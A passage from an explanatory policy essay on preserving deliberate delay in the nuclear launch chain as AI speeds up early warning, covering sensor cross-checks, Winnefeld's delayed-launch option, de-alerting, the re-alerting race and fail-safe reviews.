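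Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also have kept AI out of an earlier step, choosing nuclear targets, and so out of preparing the options that a president sees. The committee left that ban out. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense act, while the Senate's was still the committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

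A less prominent part of the same draft might do more for the people between a warning and a launch. It would require the Pentagon to record system failures, unintended behavior and "near-miss events" involving autonomous weapons and military AI. If that included warning software, the official record would cover cases in which an officer caught a false alert in time, and the Pentagon could also record how long the officer had needed.

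## Keeping delay on purpose

If some of the minutes in the launch chain help people catch errors, officials could require that those minutes be kept. IEX, a US stock exchange, for example, deliberately delays incoming orders by about 350 millionths of a second by sending them through a 38-mile coil of fiber-optic cable. During the delay, IEX's computers receive new prices from other exchanges and adjust some of the orders already waiting, so that a faster trader cannot profit from an out-of-date price. Paul Ohm, a law professor, and Jonathan Frankle, a computer scientist, call deliberately slow designs like this "desirable inefficiency".

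The coil meets all four conditions for delay to catch an error. New prices arrive, a computer reads them, it can change the waiting orders, and the trade has not yet happened. IEX could choose a sensible delay because it knew how long the prices took to arrive. It also cannot quietly shorten the delay, because the delay is part of the rules that the US securities regulator approved. A delay for checking nuclear warnings would be harder to choose, because nobody can test it on real attacks the way IEX can test its delay on real trades every day.

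### Required checks before the decision

The cheapest proposal is to require officers to compare independent sources. Strategic Air Command adopted such a rule after June 1980. A version for automated warning could forbid NORAD to report medium or high confidence until officers at two separate posts had compared the software's output with direct data from the satellites and radars. Each post would have to keep those direct feeds and a telephone line to the others, but the missiles and their crews would not change.

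This check would catch processing faults, such as the simulated attack of 1979. Catching a misleading signal from the sensor itself, such as the sunlight that probably caused Petrov's alarm, would also require another sensor watching the same place from a different angle.

The Pentagon could also set a minimum checking time. If software assessed a warning in ten seconds, the Pentagon could keep today's three-minute deadline and tell officers to spend the remaining time checking the direct data. Presidents would hear of a warning no later than they do now, but they would not get the extra notice that automation could have given them.

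A minimum time is not much use alone, because an officer who already believes the screen will just wait until the time is up. The Pentagon could test whether officers were checking by running surprise drills in which only the combined picture showed an attack, and recording how long they took to notice the discrepancy.

Reserving time for duty officers is hardest with submarine missiles, because the president would have three minutes at most and any reserved minute would come out of that time. Officials would therefore be tempted to allow exceptions in a crisis, as Strategic Command does with the second button press for regional warnings. Such an exception would remove the check when people were most ready to believe a false warning.

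Another country's sensors could also provide independent evidence. Ford recounts two attempts by the United States and Russia to arrange this. In 1997 they agreed to build two satellites that would send launch data directly to both governments, but the project had collapsed by 2004 after cost overruns and friction between the organizations involved. In 2000 they agreed to open a joint center for sharing early-warning data, but disputes over issues such as legal liability delayed it, and it had still not opened ten years later.

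A faulty chip in Colorado would not affect a Russian radar, so shared data could expose many equipment errors. But in a crisis, US officers would be asking the suspected attacker whether it had attacked. Jointly owned satellites that sent data directly to both capitals would partly avoid that problem.

### An order the president can cancel

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, commanded NORAD and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) proposes an option he calls "decide under attack". A president unsure about a warning could order a response to begin a few hours later. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out. If no warheads landed, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces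 would go ahead. The president could still choose an immediate launch.

Waiting is difficult mainly because a president who gives no order until warheads land needs a command system that can survive them. Under Winnefeld's option, the president gives the order before they land and needs a working command system only to cancel or change it. If the warning was false, nobody has attacked that system, so the president should still be able to cancel the order.

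This would catch almost any false warning, even one that nobody could detect from inside the chain, because the expected explosions would not occur. The cancellation could take 38 minutes, as Hawaii's correction of its missile alert did, and still leave plenty of time.

Winnefeld acknowledges that deliberate delay could fail if a false warning and a delayed launch order coincided with the loss of the whole command system in peacetime, or with the sudden incapacitation of a president who had no successor at hand. He considers the odds of this minuscule, but after watching many exercises, he thinks a president would very probably be uncertain during those minutes.

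He may be too confident about the odds, because the failures could have a common cause. A cyberattack might feed false data to the warning system and cut the president's communications. The forces would then carry out an order that the president was trying to cancel. Designers could reduce this danger by sending cancellations over a separate route.

The option also would not help if a president firmly believed a false warning and chose to launch at once. High confidence scores from automated assessment could make this more likely.

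Submarine crews would need procedures for holding an order for hours while listening for a cancellation. Launch orders already include a launch time, so the change might involve war plans and training more than new equipment.

Some critics say bombers already provide this option, because commanders can call them back. Winnefeld replies that bombers are a small part of the force and rarely on alert, and that nobody can guarantee their survival or communications. Others object that waiting would probably sacrifice the land-based missiles, and ask why the country should then keep them. Winnefeld would keep them in case the other weapons had a technical fault, and for presidents who were certain enough to launch immediately.

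It is hard to know whether a president would choose to wait. In the experiments, more people declined to launch when that was an explicit option, which suggests that listing a choice makes people more likely to take it. A delayed order might also suit a president who just wanted to get the decision over with, because it would still be reversible.

The briefing might discourage the president from delaying. According to Blair, people who stand in for the president in exercises complain that the process "jams" them into deciding too early. Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that US policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but that the military never accepted this at the operational level. If the briefing officer mentioned the delayed option last, or advised against it, few presidents would be likely to choose it.

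In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019), Paul Davis, a former Pentagon official, suggests planning on the assumption that a response to a surprise nuclear attack could wait many hours. Launching before impact would be an option only on extreme alert, and even then it would not be the default. Davis opposes further cuts in US strategic weapons and supports modernizing them, so support for waiting is not limited to advocates of disarmament. His exception for extreme alert makes sense for deterrence, because a real attack is most likely in a crisis, but it would bring back the short deadline when leaders were also most likely to believe a false alarm.

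Extra approvals are another kind of planned delay, meant to guard against a bad order rather than a false warning. Davis would require an independent authority, such as the secretary of defense or leaders of Congress, to agree before a president used nuclear weapons first. Blair would send a first-use order through the secretary of defense and senior officers, who could intercept it before it reached the crews. Schlesinger's informal 1974 instruction would in effect become law. When no missiles are on the way, an hour spent on approvals does little harm.

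Blair doubts that extra approvals would help during launch on warning, because they would not add time or information. He cites a contrary proposal by Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, who would require the next two people in the line of succession to agree to any nuclear launch. If the command center could not reach other officials, the president could decide alone.

### Missiles that take longer to launch

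De-alerting means changing the weapons so that nobody can launch them quickly. The idea dates back to at least 1973, when the arms-control official Fred Iklé proposed that Washington and Moscow replace their "doomsday catapults" with weapons that could not be launched swiftly (quoted in Ford). Blair wants the United States to stop planning and training for launch on warning. It could then de-alert its silo missiles or get rid of them.

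If preparing a missile takes longer than an enemy missile's flight, people will learn that a warning was false before they can launch in response. The delay works even if the president fully believes the warning, which is its great advantage over Winnefeld's option. It would not stop a president who still wanted to launch hours later, or who blamed the wrong country for a real explosion.

A short delay could make matters worse. If a new safety step added five minutes to the crews' work, a president who wanted to save the land-based missiles would have to decide by minute 12 of Blair's schedule instead of minute 17, possibly before the radars had confirmed the attack. The president would have five fewer minutes to decide, and the five minutes added after the decision would be much less useful. De-alerting therefore has to delay a launch long enough to rule out launch on warning.

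The methods differ greatly in how much time they add. Ford reviews several and finds problems with each:

| Method | Added time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Set a switch in each silo that blocks outside launch signals | A few minutes | Crews can easily reverse it, and the other side cannot verify it |
| Remove a part called an inverter from submarine missiles | Somewhat longer | Crews can reinstall it at sea without the other side knowing |
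| Send submarines out without their missiles' guidance sets | Until the crew gets them back | The submarine is exposed while it collects them |
| Store warheads away from missiles | Potentially hours or days | Storage sites become targets, and submarines must return to port |

The 1991 stand-down is the usual precedent for de-alerting. The United States took its bombers off 15-minute alert, and both it and the Soviet Union took thousands of warheads off high alert. Ford points out that the two sides no longer needed most of those weapons. The stand-down showed that de-alerting was physically possible, which was not in dispute, but it did not show how de-alerting would work for an entire arsenal that a country meant to keep.

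The main military objection to giving up launch on warning is that a first strike could destroy the land-based missiles in their silos. Blair accepts this risk because he thinks deterrence should depend on forces that can survive. The submarines can survive, but he expects that an enemy first strike would destroy the command network within minutes or hours. He therefore thinks giving up launch on warning requires a much stronger network, with cheap satellites that the military could replace quickly and command posts on land and at sea that could last as long as the submarines. In 2020 he put the cost at perhaps $8 billion a year or more, up from $4 billion.

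The same spending would also improve decisions about real attacks. The minutes now set aside for a launch decision could be used to evacuate the president and possible successors. Blair repeats a retired general's account of an exercise in which President Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive response. A few hours' delay might let a president reconsider such an order.

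Finally, the delay could come after launch, if missiles carried devices that destroy them on a radio command. The Soviet Union fitted some submarine missiles with such devices in case they strayed off course, according to Ford. On Blair's schedule, US missiles would reach Russia at least 20 minutes after the Russian warheads should have landed, so the president would have time to learn that the warning was false. But Russian radars would still detect the missiles, and Russia might fire back before they were destroyed. An enemy could also try to steal or imitate the destruct command.

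### The race to re-alert

Ford, a former US arms-control official, makes the most important argument against de-alerting. He thinks its supporters look only at the minutes between a warning and an impact and forget the days or weeks of crisis beforehand. If missiles take a day to get ready, a worried leader has to start preparing them early. The other side sees this, fears an attack and starts preparing its own missiles. Whoever finishes first then has a reason to strike while the other is still defenseless. Skeptics compare this with the summer of 1914, when each European power feared that its rivals would mobilize first. On this view, de-alerting could leave leaders with fewer days to settle a crisis, even though it gives them more minutes during an alarm.

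As a candidate, Obama promised to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert", but his administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review rejected lower alert rates because an adversary might have an incentive to attack before US forces were ready again.

Verification does not solve the problem. If each country can watch the other's missiles, it will quickly see re-alerting begin and hurry to keep up. If it cannot, it has reason to keep some weapons secretly ready in case the other is cheating. Ford thinks the worst case might be that both cheat and each believes the other has not, since one could then strike believing it was safe. The two countries would also need to take the same time to re-alert, even though their forces are very different. Russian experts quoted in an EastWest Institute report called this "almost insoluble".

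Blair has conceded that countries would be prone to "breakneck re-alerting" in a crisis. According to Ford, Blair answers that they would probably raise readiness gradually, and that a few ready forces, together with inactive weapons that an enemy could not destroy, would keep the process stable. This is reasonable if the inactive weapons are safe from attack, because the side that finishes re-alerting first would then gain little by striking. But it does not help much with warheads kept in a few known storage sites, and a small ready force would still leave some risk of a mistaken launch.

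The disagreement depends partly on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose de-alerting by both countries eliminated the risk of an accidental launch, and a crisis serious enough to set off a re-alerting race happened once every 20 years. On Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of that risk, 0.9% a year, de-alerting would do more harm than good only if the race caused a nuclear war in more than about one in six of those crises. At the low end of their range, 0.02% a year, the threshold would be one in 250. Someone could therefore accept every step of Ford's or Blair's argument and still disagree with him about de-alerting.

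Ford proposes keeping the missiles ready and removing the reasons to hurry. He recommends missile defense and, above all, command and communications systems that can survive an attack, so that a president does not have to rush. Blair agrees with him about command and communications, but they differ on whether a president who could still launch within minutes would hold back. Missile defense is more contentious because a system that could stop a weakened retaliation might make the country that has it more willing to strike first, or make its rivals think so.

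Winnefeld's option largely avoids the re-alerting problem. It leaves the weapons as ready as they are now, so no one would need to race to restore their readiness, and there is no change for another country to verify. For the same reason, it does not stop anyone from launching too soon.

### Reviewing what each upgrade removes

The proposals so far would each add or protect delay at one point in the chain. A review of the whole system could show where delay is disappearing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, promotes independent "fail-safe reviews", in which a country periodically examines its nuclear weapons and related systems for ways they could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* stresses that each country can do this alone, without a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026),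 by contrast, relies on agreements between countries to turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.

The United States has held two such reviews. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, led the first in the early 1990s, and the government later adopted improvements it had identified. Congress ordered the second in the defense act for fiscal year 2022. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, this review covered the warning and attack assessment systems, among other things, and one of its aims was to prevent a launch based on a false warning. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress.

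In September 2026, NTI called for a new generation of reviews that take AI into account. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if AI has shortened the available time so much that people must rely on AI to keep up. It also warns that earlier reviews may have rested on assumptions that no longer hold, for example that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

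NTI's examples of safeguards are coded locks, safety switches and the two-person rule. These guard mainly against unauthorized use and accidental detonation, and none of them gives a duty officer time to doubt a warning. Reviewers who wanted to protect that time would need to ask more specifically which human step each upgrade removes or shortens, and who will now see what the person doing that step used to see. They could then add up the lost time across all the offices involved. They might have noticed, for instance, when the Minuteman crews' 11 minutes shrank to three.

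That would be a big job. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the systems in the chain, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Reviews thirty years apart would also miss most software changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency jointly write standard guidance for assessing AI risks. That guidance could make the question about human steps part of every purchase, which would catch a lost check before the equipment was installed.

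Officials would still need to decide how much delay is enough. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, modeled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. A ceiling would let engineers shorten the delay if they made the system safer in another way. But published estimates of that probability vary so widely that an office could probably find an estimation method that put its own system under the ceiling.

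The time crews have to find an error and the time they need in surprise drills are much easier to measure. In the simple survival model, giving crews three times the mean time they need would leave about 5% of errors undetected. A requirement written as a ratio of these two times would allow a shorter delay if better tools helped crews find errors faster, but not if the tools only made the warning arrive sooner. The drills could include only the kinds of error their designers had thought of, so the real figure would probably be higher than 5%.
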